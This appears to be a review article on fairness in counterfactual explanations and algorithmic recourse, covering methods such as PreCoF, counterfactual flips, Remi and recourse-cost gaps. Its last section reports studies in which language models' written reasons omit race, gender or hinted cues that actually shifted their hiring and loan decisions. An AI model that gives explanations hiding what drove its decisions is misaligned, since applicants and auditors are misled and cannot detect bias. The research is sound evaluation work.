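In a small example, a model predicts that a pupil will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts failure for four of five girls and three of five boys. Changing schools would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so school scores 2/3. IQ scores −1/3, because a higher IQ would reverse the prediction for one boy and no girls. The pupils' hobbies score zero because the model does not use them, even though they are the feature most closely correlated with sex.

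Goethals and colleagues applied the method to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on five public datasets. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

| Data and prediction | Explicit bias | Feature with the highest PreCoF | Gap with the protected feature | Gap without it | Gap without either feature |
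|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | against 13 women and 1 man | marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia: no reoffending | against 7 foreigners and no locals | national group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| US communities: not violent | none | share of children born to parents who never married | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Portuguese pupils: above-average grade | against 3 boys and no girls | school | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
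| US law students: passing the bar exam | against 45 non-white and 3 white students | LSAT score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

The Portuguese pupil data show that explanations without protected features can be misleading. Girls scored higher than boys on average at both schools, but they were more likely than boys to attend the school with lower grades. A model given each pupil's sex slightly favoured girls over otherwise identical boys, which partly offset the effect of school. Removing sex ended this explicit bias against boys but more than doubled the gap against girls. The second model therefore underrated girls more than the first, although its explanations could not mention sex. The dataset has only 649 pupils, so the exact figures are uncertain.

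Removing the feature with the highest score almost closed the gap for the young offenders, where national group obviously stood in for being foreign. It made little difference in the Adult dataset, probably because the data still contained a "relationship" feature whose value "husband" applied only to men. Goethals and colleagues recommend that experts discuss whether each such feature is a legitimate ground for the prediction, rather than removing it automatically.

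They had to write their own search for counterfactuals to find these patterns, since an ordinary explainer may return a different counterfactual first. Their search also accepts unrealistic counterfactuals. If all the men in a hiring dataset were tall and all the women short, an explainer that required realistic results could never show that a woman would have got the job if she were taller. An existing explainer called NICE showed the same general patterns but was less reliable at finding every case of explicit bias.

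PreCoF can also miss a cause of unequal approval rates, because it examines only people with unfavourable predictions. At the bank that penalises part-time work, all 60 refused women and all 20 refused men would have got a loan if they had worked full-time. Both shares are 100%, so working hours score zero, even though the penalty is the only reason the bank approves 40% of women but 80% of men.

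The score also depends on how close each group is to the threshold. The program tries only single changes, so it finds no explanation for people who would need two. Among the law students, almost every feature appeared more often in the explanations of white students, because white students with unfavourable predictions were closer to passing and a single change was more often enough.

A proxy can influence every score without PreCoF detecting it. Goethals and colleagues assigned a random sex to each customer in a bank dataset and added a feature correlated with both sex and the outcome. They then trained a small decision tree on the data, leaving out sex. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the added feature changed the scores but reversed no predictions, so PreCoF did not report it. At a threshold of 0.7, PreCoF ranked it first. SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features, identified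 it at every threshold. An auditor who cares about decisions rather than scores can reasonably prefer PreCoF, but has to repeat the test whenever the threshold changes.

### Whether success means looking like a man

Another approach is to test whether the counterfactual appears to belong to a different group from the original person. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, train one classifier to make decisions without protected features and a second to predict a person's sex or race from the same data. For each refused person, an explainer produces 100 altered records that the first classifier would accept, and the second classifier predicts the group of each. Cornacchia and colleagues treat it as a sign of bias if a woman's record is accepted only after changes that lead the second classifier to classify it as a man's.

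They call the share of altered records that change group "counterfactual flips", and define a model as fair if this share is the same for both groups.

The tests covered seven standard types of model and three that try to reduce bias. On the Adult dataset, the flip rate for women exceeded the rate for men by 67 to 74 percentage points in all seven standard models. Removing every protected feature and every feature clearly correlated with one left only six features. The gap remained, but ranged from 18 to 92 points depending on the model. The neural network with the 92-point gap did best of all ten models on a common fairness test, which checks whether women and men who have high incomes are equally likely to be predicted to have them.

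This method flags the bank that PreCoF misses. If a refused woman's record is altered to show full-time work, a classifier that predicts sex from working hours will label the record as a man's. But it would do so whether or not the bank had a good reason to penalize part-time work.

For the same reason, the large gaps on Adult do not prove that the models were unfair. Cornacchia and colleagues' figures for the dataset imply that about 85% of high earners were men, so even a perfectly accurate model would tend to accept records that look male. A flip shows that the features of successful people are more common among men, and someone still has to judge whether the model may use those features.

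Cornacchia and colleagues measured how strongly changes in each feature correlate with changes in the guessed sex. In the reduced version of Adult, longer working hours made a record look more male, and a clerical job made it look more female.

The results also depend on the explainer and the second classifier. One debiasing method cut the gap on Adult to 8 points when the explainer could invent records, but only to 54 when it had to pick real people from the data. On German, the second classifier guessed sex correctly for 69% of the test group, which is no better than always guessing "man", since 69% of the people in the dataset are men. The flip rates for German, from a test group of 100 people, are therefore weak evidence.

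A further problem is that a flip counts equally whether the altered record is close to the person or far away. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*, address this by ranking the altered records from nearest to furthest and giving the nearer ones more weight:

$$\mathrm{nDCCF}=\frac{\sum_{p}(1-\mathrm{flip}_p)/\log_2(p+1)}{\sum_{p}1/\log_2(p+1)}$$

Here *p* is a record's rank, and flip<sub>*p*</sub> is 1 if the record changes group and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means no record changes group. With two records, the score is 0.39 if only the nearer one flips and 0.61 if only the further one does, whereas the simple flip rate is 50% in both cases. The score is therefore more informative about small changes, but it again requires choosing a distance.

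### Rules that describe who is affected

PreCoF and flip rates describe whole groups. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, try to identify the kinds of applicant for whom a protected feature changes the decision. They argue that an explanation of one decision cannot identify them, because discrimination is a relation between two people.

The tool Remi gives each person a counterpart who differs in a protected feature. It adjusts anything else that has to change, so that a "husband" becomes a "wife". It runs the model on both and labels the pair by whether the decisions match. It then trains a decision tree to predict from the other features which pairs will get different decisions. Each branch that ends in different decisions is a rule that describes a set of affected people.

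One test program uses college rank, where a lower number is better, and years of experience to decide whom to hire. It hires anyone with a rank of 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. The program does not use ethnicity, but in the simulated population, being in one ethnic group adds five to an applicant's college rank.

For an applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16th, the difference is −3, so the program hires her. If she had belonged to the disadvantaged group, her college would have ranked 21st, the difference would have been −8, and the program would have rejected her. The explanation for that rejection would be that a little over three more years of experience would have been enough, with no mention of ethnicity.

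Remi found 2,250 such pairs among 30,000 simulated applicants and produced 97 rules that covered 98% of them. One rule covered 301 pairs. It describes applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges ranked roughly 15th to 17th, who are close enough to the threshold that a difference of five places in college rank can change the decision.

Akash and colleagues also use the rules as guardrails. When an applicant matches a rule, the system withholds the automatic decision and can pass the case to a human reviewer. In the hiring example, this left only 2 of the 2,250 discriminatory pairs. But the guardrail does not show what a fair decision would be, and the reviewer may be biased too.

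The example works well because the researchers wrote the code that generates the population and so knew exactly how ethnicity affected college rank, but nobody has such code for real applicants. Remi's rules were also much less accurate for a program that decides partly at random. Of the cases they flagged, 64% were discriminatory, and they missed almost half of the discriminatory cases. But a rule can still help check repairs. One of the six test programs was a supposedly repaired version of another, and Remi found about 580 discriminatory pairs in it.

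Akash and colleagues then applied the guardrails to 20 neural networks trained on Adult and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data. The guardrails reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%, more than methods that retrain the network did. For these networks, Remi could learn only from the discriminatory pairs that separate search tools found within an hour.

### The same decision for different reasons

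All these tests look for changes in decisions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) also considers people who get the same decision but for different reasons. It pairs each person with someone from the other group and sorts the pairs into four regimes:

| Regime | Same prediction? | Same reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| A: fully fair | yes | yes |
| B: hidden bias | yes | no |
| C: unfair outcome | no | yes |
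| D: severely unfair | no | no |

Each applicant's partner is a real person from the other group. Among people in that group with the same true outcome, such as having repaid a loan, the method picks the one with the most similar financial features. Experts have to decide which features count as financial. They might include income and debt but exclude postcode, because it can be a proxy for race. Using real people avoids inventing improbable ones, but the partners can differ in many ways besides their group.

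The explanations here come from integrated gradients, not counterfactuals. This method moves in small steps from a reference person to the applicant and adds up how much each feature changes the score. Both people in a pair need the same reference person. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 and the man she is paired with earns $62,000, and the average is $50,000 for women and $55,000 for men. If the method compared each with their own group's average, income would count for 10 in her score and 7 in his, even if the model treated income the same way for both. With the women's average as the reference for both, the figures are 10 and 12, which reflect the real difference in income.

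The result for each person is a list of numbers, one for each feature, which one can treat as an arrow. The measure, called counterfactual explanation consistency (CEC), depends only on the angle θ between the two partners' arrows:

$$\mathrm{CEC}=\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}-\frac{\tilde g}{\lVert\tilde g\rVert}\right\rVert=\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

Here *g* and *g̃* are the two lists. A score of 0 means that the features count in the same proportions for both people, and a score of 1 means that they have opposite effects for the two people.

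The study trained ordinary neural networks on four datasets, then trained others with added penalties for inconsistent explanations and for unequal error rates between groups.

| Data | Ordinary network: mean CEC | Ordinary network: people in regime B | With penalties: mean CEC | With penalties: people in regime B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.56 | 68% | 0.21 | 17% |
| Adult | 0.48 | 68% | 0.08 | 1% |
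| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.36 | 51% | 0.16 | 1% |
| Simulated | 0.29 | 39% | 0.28 | 30% |

(For the mortgages, the study's text gives a score of 0.26 with the penalties, but its table of results gives 0.16.)

Three established methods for equalising outcomes put about 90% of the people in the German dataset into regime B. The study concludes that such methods make decisions agree but not the reasoning behind them. But the methods did not equalise outcomes very well on this dataset either. The gap in error rates between women and men was 18 to 34 percentage points, compared with 21 for the ordinary network.

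The study also reports that on German, the penalty for inconsistent explanations eliminated the gap in error rates without the other penalty. It suggests that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fair outcomes, but a simpler explanation may be that the network approved everyone. About 70% of the people in German are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have no gap between groups and an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.8235. The study gives exactly these figures for this network. It also found that a stronger penalty pushed networks towards giving almost everyone the same prediction.

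### Whether different explanations are unfair

Regime B probably does not always indicate bias. In the simulated data, the true outcomes depended only on financial features unrelated to group. The ordinary network predicted these outcomes very accurately, yet the method put 39% of people in regime B.

Part of the reason may be that CEC can be high even when a bank applies one formula to everyone. Suppose a bank adds income and savings, in thousands of pounds, and the reference person has an income of 40 and savings of 20. A woman has an income of 45 and savings of 20, and her partner has an income of 40 and savings of 25. Both score 65. Compared with the reference person, she is ahead only on income and he is ahead only on savings, so their arrows are at right angles and the CEC is 0.71. According to the study, differences between partners can raise the score, but close matches should keep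 this effect small. However, the measure ignores the length of the arrows, so even small differences can produce a high score for anyone close to the reference person.

Neither of these applicants has grounds for complaint. Their explanations differ because their finances differ, and the bank would have treated each of them the same way if they had belonged to the other group.

Suppose that the bank counts income and savings for men but only income for women, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. A woman and a man both earn £45,000 and have £10,000 in savings. Both get the loan, so comparing their outcomes reveals no problem. But her approval depends only on her income, while his also depends on his savings. If their incomes fell to £35,000, she would be refused and he would not. The different explanations point to a disadvantage for her, and to other women whom the bank already refuses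 because of the rule. As with Lisa's admission to the college, the reasons for an unbiased decision show that the classifier is biased.

The second bank is unfair because the difference in explanations comes from the applicant's sex. An auditor can tell the two banks apart by changing just the sex on the woman's record and computing her explanation again. The explanation changes only at the second bank.

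*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* rejects this kind of test because the edited record may describe an improbable person. That does not matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether the formula uses the edited entry. A more serious limit is that the test finds nothing if the bank replaces sex with a proxy. For example, the bank might count savings only for full-time workers. Matched women and men would then often get different explanations because more women work part-time. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the bank has a good reason to ignore part-time workers' savings.

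## Measurements of what explanations ask of different groups

Two applicants can get the same explanation but need very different amounts of effort to act on it. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns at least £40,000. Six men and six women apply, and the bank refuses three of each.

| Refused applicants | Incomes | Extra income needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | £38,000, £35,000, £32,000 | £2,000, £5,000, £8,000 | £5,000 |
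| Women | £36,000, £30,000, £24,000 | £4,000, £10,000, £16,000 | £10,000 |

The bank can truthfully tell all six refused applicants that they would have got the loan if they had earned £40,000. The explanation doesn't mention sex, the rule is the same for everyone, and the bank approves half of each group. But on average, the refused women need a raise twice as large as the refused men do.

For a refused person *x*, the cost of recourse is the size of the smallest change that would get them the loan:

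$$r(x)=\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=\text{grant}$$

In this example the distance *d* is simply extra income. The gap in average cost is

$$\Delta=\left|\,\bar r_{\text{women}}-\bar r_{\text{men}}\right|$$

where each average covers only the refused members of the group. Here the gap is £5,000. Von Kügelgen and colleagues credit this measure to a 2019 paper by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to keep the gap small. It is separate from explanation consistency, the subject of *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, which compares how features count for matched people and not how far they have to go.

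Distance is only a rough measure of effort. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling every rejected student to retake a standardised test, which is much easier for students who can pay for tutoring and several attempts. Popoola and Sheppard point out that counterfactuals can be equally distant for two groups even when poverty or geography prevents one group from taking the recommended actions.

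### Costs in a causal model

Distance also ignores side effects, such as the extra savings that a raise may bring. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore define the cost of recourse as the cost of the cheapest action that succeeds once its effects have followed through a causal model. Their standard for groups compares averages of this cost. Their standard for individuals asks how much a person's cost would change in another group, and the individual gap is the largest such change:

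$$\Delta_{\text{ind}}=\max_{x,\,a}\ \left|\,r(x)-r(x_{a})\right|$$

Here *x*<sub>*a*</sub> is the same person as they would be if they belonged to group *a*, including the effects of that difference on their other features, as in counterfactual fairness. Equal average costs don't guarantee fairness to individuals. Men and women could have the same average cost even if every refused applicant would have got the loan, and so had a cost of zero, as a member of the other sex.

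A counterfactually fair classifier can also require larger changes from one group than from another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this with an example that fits the bank. Suppose that income, in thousands of pounds, is 40 + *U* for men and 40 + 2*U* for women, where *U* again stands for background factors. The woman on £30,000 has a *U* of −5, so as a man she would have earned £35,000. The bank would have refused her either way, as it would everyone with a negative *U*, so its decisions are counterfactually fair. But she needs £10,000 more, and as a man she would have needed only £5,000 more. For the woman on £24,000, the difference between these two amounts is £8,000, which is the bank's individual gap.

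The example works because a yes-or-no decision is the same no matter how far below the threshold someone is. If the classifier returned a probability of approval that rose with income, her probability would have been higher had she been a man, and the classifier would no longer be counterfactually fair.

A model guarantees individually fair recourse if it uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect and both groups can take the same actions with the same effort. The second condition would fail if law or custom kept women out of certain jobs. In one simulation, using only unaffected features reduced the individual gap to zero but cut accuracy from 86.5% to 65.5%. Adding the background factors as inputs restored the accuracy, but nobody observes these factors outside a simulation. On the same data, Gupta and colleagues' method cut the gap in average distance from 0.96 to 0.04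 with an accuracy of 68.1%, but left most of the individual gap.

These measures can be noisy. One classifier with an individual gap of zero still showed a difference of 0.90 between the groups' average costs, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary classifier. The background factors had the same distribution in both groups, so the true averages must have been equal. The 0.90 difference is probably due to chance, since each average covered only 50 people.

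Von Kügelgen and colleagues also measured the discrimination they found in the Adult data. They trained a classifier without sex, age or nationality and calculated the recourse that required the least effort for 80 people, ten from each combination of the three. They then repeated the calculation for each person as if that person belonged to each of the other seven groups. The required effort changed by 24.3 on average and by 61.5 at most.

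The largest change was for a married woman aged at least 38 who was not a US national and worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost action, at 67.0, was to work 92 hours a week. If she had been an American man in the same age group, she would have needed a professional degree and a job with a private employer, at a cost of 5.5.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the scale. Her cost of 67 equals the number of extra hours, so one more hour a week seems to count about as much as one more level of education. That would mean a professional degree takes a tenth of the effort of a longer working week, and few people would agree. The stronger finding is that the recommended action itself depended on nationality and sex, although the classifier used neither.

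### When a small gap is misleading

The gap in average cost between groups covers only people who were refused. Suppose a bank refuses 100 of 2,000 men and 1,000 of 2,000 women, and every refused applicant needs £5,000 more. The gap is zero, but women are ten times as likely to need recourse. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore multiply a group's average cost by its refusal rate, which here gives £250 for men and £2,500 for women.

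They also define a social burden, which counts only qualified people, such as applicants who would have repaid the loan. It is how much the people wrongly refused by the classifier would have to change, on average, to be accepted, multiplied by the share of qualified people it wrongly refuses.

Even a gap in burden can be a poor measure of unfairness, because a lender can close it by making recourse harder for the better-off group. Barrainkua and colleagues propose reducing the burden on the worst-off group instead. Their method repeatedly retrains the classifier, each time giving more weight to qualified people for whom recourse is hard, and it requires no data on sex or race. In one test on the Adult dataset, it reduced the burden on the worse-off sex from 1.29 to 0.79 and slightly improved accuracy. The burden fell for both sexes, but the gap between them grew from 0.04 to 0.21.

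They compared this with a standard method that equalises the rate of favourable predictions among qualified men and women. That method increased the burden to 1.65, which they take as evidence that fairer predictions can make recourse worse. This is weak evidence, because the reported rate of favourable predictions after the adjustment was zero for both sexes, and a classifier that rejects everyone will impose a heavy burden whatever the reason for the rejections.

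### Making explanations equally demanding

*Explain it in the Same Way!*, by André Artelt and Barbara Hammer, describes a way to equalise the amount of change that counterfactuals require of two groups without changing the classifier. The method first computes ordinary counterfactuals for both groups and finds which group must change more on average. For each new person, it randomly draws the amount of change required of one member of that group. It then searches for a counterfactual as usual, but penalises any that requires less change than the amount drawn.

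At the bank with the £40,000 threshold, the program would draw from the women's costs of £4,000, £10,000 and £16,000. If it drew £10,000 for the man on £35,000, he would be told that he would have got the loan on £45,000. That is true, but £40,000 would have been enough. If the penalty always raised the cost to at least the amount drawn, the average cost in the explanations would rise from £5,000 to about £10,600 for men and from £10,000 to about £12,700 for women. This would cut the gap by more than half but give both groups worse advice.

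The published results follow the same pattern. Artelt and Hammer tested three types of classifier on three datasets. Before the adjustment, the gap between groups was small in most cases, but not in data on crime in US communities, with race as the protected attribute. For logistic regression on these data, the adjustment raised the median size of the required change from 1.75 to 2.06 for one group and from 1.20 to 1.91 for the other, so the gap shrank from 0.55 to 0.15. The required changes grew for both groups in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

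In another version, where every counterfactual had to be a real record from the training data, the gap for logistic regression on the crime data fell from 6.8 to 0.2. The size of the change required of the worse-off group stayed almost the same, while that required of the other group rose from 55.3 to 61.6.

### Whether fairer predictions bring fairer recourse

*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) tested whether methods that make predictions fairer also reduce gaps in recourse between groups. It used Adult and four credit datasets: German credit, Taiwanese credit cards, American home equity loans, and Give Me Credit. It compared groups by sex in Adult and the Taiwanese data, by sex and marital status in the German data, by age in Give Me Credit, and by length of credit history in the home equity data.

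They trained logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each dataset, and used three programs to find counterfactuals. What-If picks the most similar real person with a favourable prediction. NICE copies features one at a time from such a person. MOC improves a population of made-up records over many rounds, balancing several goals. From MOC's results, they kept the record nearest to the applicant. All three programs held the protected feature fixed, so every explanation was protected-free with respect to that feature.

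They compared groups by the distance to the counterfactual, the number of features changed, and the margin by which the altered record passed the threshold. For each measure *M* the gap was

$$B_M=\max\bigl(0,\ \bar M_{\text{unprivileged}}-\bar M_{\text{privileged}}\bigr)$$

The choice of classifier made no statistically significant difference to any of the three gaps, though tests on only five datasets could easily have missed one. The choice of search program did affect the gaps in distance and margin. What-If put the unprivileged groups at the greatest disadvantage, while MOC produced gaps close to zero in distance and number of features, so much of a measured gap can come from the search program. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that MOC does better because it doesn't depend on finding similar people in the data, where an unprivileged group may have few members.

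They then changed the training data in three ways. Reweighting gives more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome, and uniform resampling evens them out by repeating or dropping records. Preferential resampling also repeats or drops records, but chooses those near the decision boundary. Reweighting and uniform resampling often brought approval rates closer together, but they increased the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121 and 0.0125, respectively, and the gap in margin from 0.200 to 0.234 and 0.270. Preferential resampling reduced the gap in margin to 0.0925.

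The gaps in distance are small. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and averages over all features, so with 20 features a gap of 0.012 amounts to about a quarter of one feature's range. The formula counts any gap that favors the unprivileged group as zero, so chance alone would produce a positive average. Chance is a concern here because each comparison covered at most 50 people per group, and only 14 and 22 in the German data. In the home equity data, the formula could count only gaps against the group labeled unprivileged, even though the models approved that group at about 1.7 times the rate of the other.

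Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling for improving both predictions and recourse. The evidence is weak, because the four training strategies did not differ significantly in margin or in the number of features changed. On Adult, preferential resampling brought women's and men's rates of favourable predictions close together, but high-income women became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as high-income men to get a favourable prediction. Cavus and Yardimci's more cautious conclusion, that fairer predictions do not guarantee fairer recourse, is sound and agrees with the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues.

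### One list of options for both groups

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, look for a short list of actions that serves both groups equally well. They consider four criteria:

- Individual equal effectiveness: everyone picks the cheapest action that works for them, and similar shares of both groups can find one.
- Group equal effectiveness: a single action works for similar shares of both groups.
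- Equal choice of recourse: both groups have the same number of actions that work for at least 60% of their members.
- Hybrid fairness: the list satisfies both individual equal effectiveness and equal choice.

Suppose the bank offers two options, a raise of £5,000 and a raise of £16,000. Everyone has an option that works, so individual effectiveness is equal. But the smaller raise works for two of the three refused men and only one of the three women, so men have two widely useful options and women have one. Replacing the £5,000 raise with one of £10,000 gives both groups two. The list now satisfies the hybrid criterion, but the man who needed £2,000 has no option below £10,000.

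Ezzeddine and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out changes to the list and learns from a score. The score rewards actions that work for many people and penalises large changes and differences between the groups. They tested lists of up to five actions on the Adult dataset, the SSL criminal justice dataset and a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, and compared the results with ordinary explainers such as NICE. Each cell below gives the figures for the two protected groups.

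| Data | Method | People with an explanation that works | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Individual | 92%, 93% | 0.19, 0.22 | 2.6, 2.7 |
| Alzheimer's | Group | 93%, 92% | 0.20, 0.21 | 2.7, 2.8 |
| Alzheimer's | Hybrid | 97%, 99% | 0.20, 0.21 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| Alzheimer's | NICE | 100%, 100% | 0.41, 0.42 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Adult | Individual | 97%, 99% | 0.07, 0.07 | 1.1, 1.1 |
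| Adult | Group | 99%, 100% | 0.12, 0.12 | 2.7, 2.7 |
| Adult | Hybrid | 98%, 99% | 0.08, 0.08 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| Adult | NICE | 100%, 100% | 0.21, 0.20 | 1.2, 1.3 |
| SSL | Individual | 92%, 92% | 0.09, 0.14 | 1.1, 1.4 |
| SSL | Group | 99%, 97% | 0.19, 0.19 | 2.0, 1.9 |
| SSL | Hybrid | 92%, 92% | 0.28, 0.26 | 1.1, 1.4 |
| SSL | NICE | 100%, 100% | 0.05, 0.10 | 1.1, 1.3 |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that fairness need not reduce quality much. That is reasonable for Adult, where the hybrid lists led to smaller changes than NICE, though across more features. But on SSL, the hybrid lists required changes two to three times as large as the individual lists did, and left 8% of people without an explanation that worked. Equal choice alone did worst on the Alzheimer's data, where it failed for 16% to 18% of people.

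People also cannot make many of the recommended changes. The program could alter features such as age at the latest arrest in SSL and the score on a memory test in the Alzheimer's data. For these datasets, the success rates show what the classifier would predict for an altered record, but they are not evidence that anyone could obtain a better outcome.

### Whether to change the model or the explanation

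One objection to equalising explanations is that it leaves the decisions unchanged. The bank in the earlier example gives men a 5-point bonus, and it refuses a woman and a man who both earn £33,000. With sex held fixed, her nearest counterfactual is an income of £40,000 and his is £35,000. Comparing the two explanations shows that the bank requires women to earn more.

A program that equalises the changes required of different groups could tell the man that he would have got the loan on £40,000. This is also true, but the two explanations now match and neither mentions sex, so the only visible sign of the bonus is gone. Hinns and colleagues define fairwashing as manipulating explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. Equalising the explanations can have the same effect even if nobody means to deceive.

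The methods differ in what they alter:

| Source | What changes |
|---|---|
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | the model's inputs, or the applicants' circumstances |
| Barrainkua and colleagues | the model |
| *Explain it in the Same Way!* | the explanations only |
| Cavus and Yardimci | the model, through its training data; in separate tests, the explainer |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues | the explanations, after training the model for fairness |

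Ezzeddine and colleagues train the model for fairness first to avoid fairwashing. They accept a model if the groups' approval rates and error rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. This makes a badly biased model less likely, but a model that gives men a small bonus could still pass.

Defenders of equal recourse can reply that it matters in its own right. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that ordinary fairness criteria treat people as unable to change, whereas recourse considers their effort. If members of one group must work harder than similar people in another to reach the same goal, they do not have equal opportunity, even if every prediction is accurate.

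This is a good reason to care about how much effort recourse really takes, but it doesn't justify telling the better-off group to change more than they need to. The bank's rule, not the explanation, determines what the man on £33,000 must earn. Telling him to earn £40,000 does nothing for the woman and may keep him from a loan he could have had sooner. Changing only the explanations does help when the explainer has been recommending unnecessary changes to one group, as What-If seems to do. A better search then finds smaller changes for that group, which saves its members effort.

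Sometimes changing the model can't solve the problem either. When incomes are more spread out in one group, as at the bank with the £40,000 threshold, von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that only a classifier that approves everyone or no one could equalise the costs of recourse exactly. They suggest subsidies for refused members of the group with the higher costs. In their simulation, the most effective subsidy goes to those furthest below the threshold and, by their formulas, closes about 85% of the gap without changing any decisions. It was also the most expensive they compared, and whoever funds it bears a cost that the bank would have borne if the model had been changed instead.

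## Experiments on language models that explain their own decisions

Search programs produced all the counterfactuals in the tests so far. They altered a record, ran the classifier on it and reported an alteration that changed the decision. The explanation might leave things out, but it was true of the classifier. Large language models, which are programs that generate text, can also write explanations. A bank can give one a loan file and ask for a decision with reasons. The model generates the reasons as it does any other text, and nothing in that process checks them against what would change the decision.

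### Changing only the name

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by making two copies of a résumé or loan file that differ only in the applicant's name or another demographic cue. They compare the model's decisions over many pairs and check whether the written reasons mention the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an early study of this kind, Turpin and colleagues added text to ordinary test questions that hinted at a particular answer. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning rarely if ever mentioned the hints.

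Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the design to hiring. They gave models real résumés with names that suggested the applicant was Black or White and female or male, and told the models not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

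Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords about race and gender and also had a language model read it. Neither method found any mention of either. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision differed between the two copies of the résumé, and the reasoning again never mentioned race or gender.

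These reasons are answers to "why", and a true one would be good evidence of fairness. By the theorem of Darwiche and Hirth, a decision with a protected-free sufficient reason is unbiased. But both copies of each résumé listed the same qualifications and only one copy got an interview, so the qualifications in the reasoning did not guarantee the decision. (A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some of the 63 differences may be chance. Chance would not favour one group by 10 points.)

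Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés about membership of a college alumni network. Models preferred applicants from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse to those from Georgetown and Emory. To test whether race was behind this, they used a separate dataset to find how the models' activations (the numbers they compute internally) differ between texts about Black and White people. They then set the activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that difference. The gap between the colleges shrank, which suggests that the models had treated the college as a sign of race even when the résumés had no names.

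### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which attributes to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice. One language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decisions. For each attribute, the system writes two versions of every application, one with the attribute and one without, and runs the model under test on both. The system reports an attribute if the attribute shifts decisions significantly and the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decisions differ. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply certain biases and hide them. The system detected 85% of these biases.

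One study tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Factors that the models didn't mention in their explanations shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. In one pair of applicants with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model's reasoning treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem for one and as outweighed by good credit for the other. The study also found influences that nobody had asked about, such as formal writing in loan applications.

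Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly. It mentioned one racial cue in 67.5% of its ordinary replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes added that the applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan. Judging decisions by whether their explanations mention a protected feature would count against Grok, although its decisions depended on such features no more than the other models' decisions did.

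Researchers disagree about whether leaving out an influence makes an explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the explanation may only be incomplete, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They repeated the test with hints on three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion and they drew 16 replies instead of one, the chance that at least one reply mentioned the hint rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra replies made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

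Their point is reasonable, because a cue that affects few decisions should appear in few explanations. But it does not explain the results of Gillani and Baig (2026). *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* asked seven language models, most of them small, to choose one of five invented doctors and briefly give a reason. A female name raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with White ones. By the paper's measure, gender and ethnicity each accounted for at least 3% of the influence on the models' choices, but the stated reasons mentioned either one at most 0.03% of the time. In any case, an applicant usually receives one explanation. If it omits the attribute that decided her case, she cannot use it to discover the bias, whether the explanation is false or merely incomplete.

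### Which groups gain

In all three of these studies of decisions about people, the effects of gender, race and ethnicity mostly favoured women and minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues found more than 40 such effects, all in that direction, counting different ways of signalling the same attribute separately. This pattern is recent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. Later models favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points and female names by up to 5.8, or showed no significant gap. However, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that models penalise disabled candidates.

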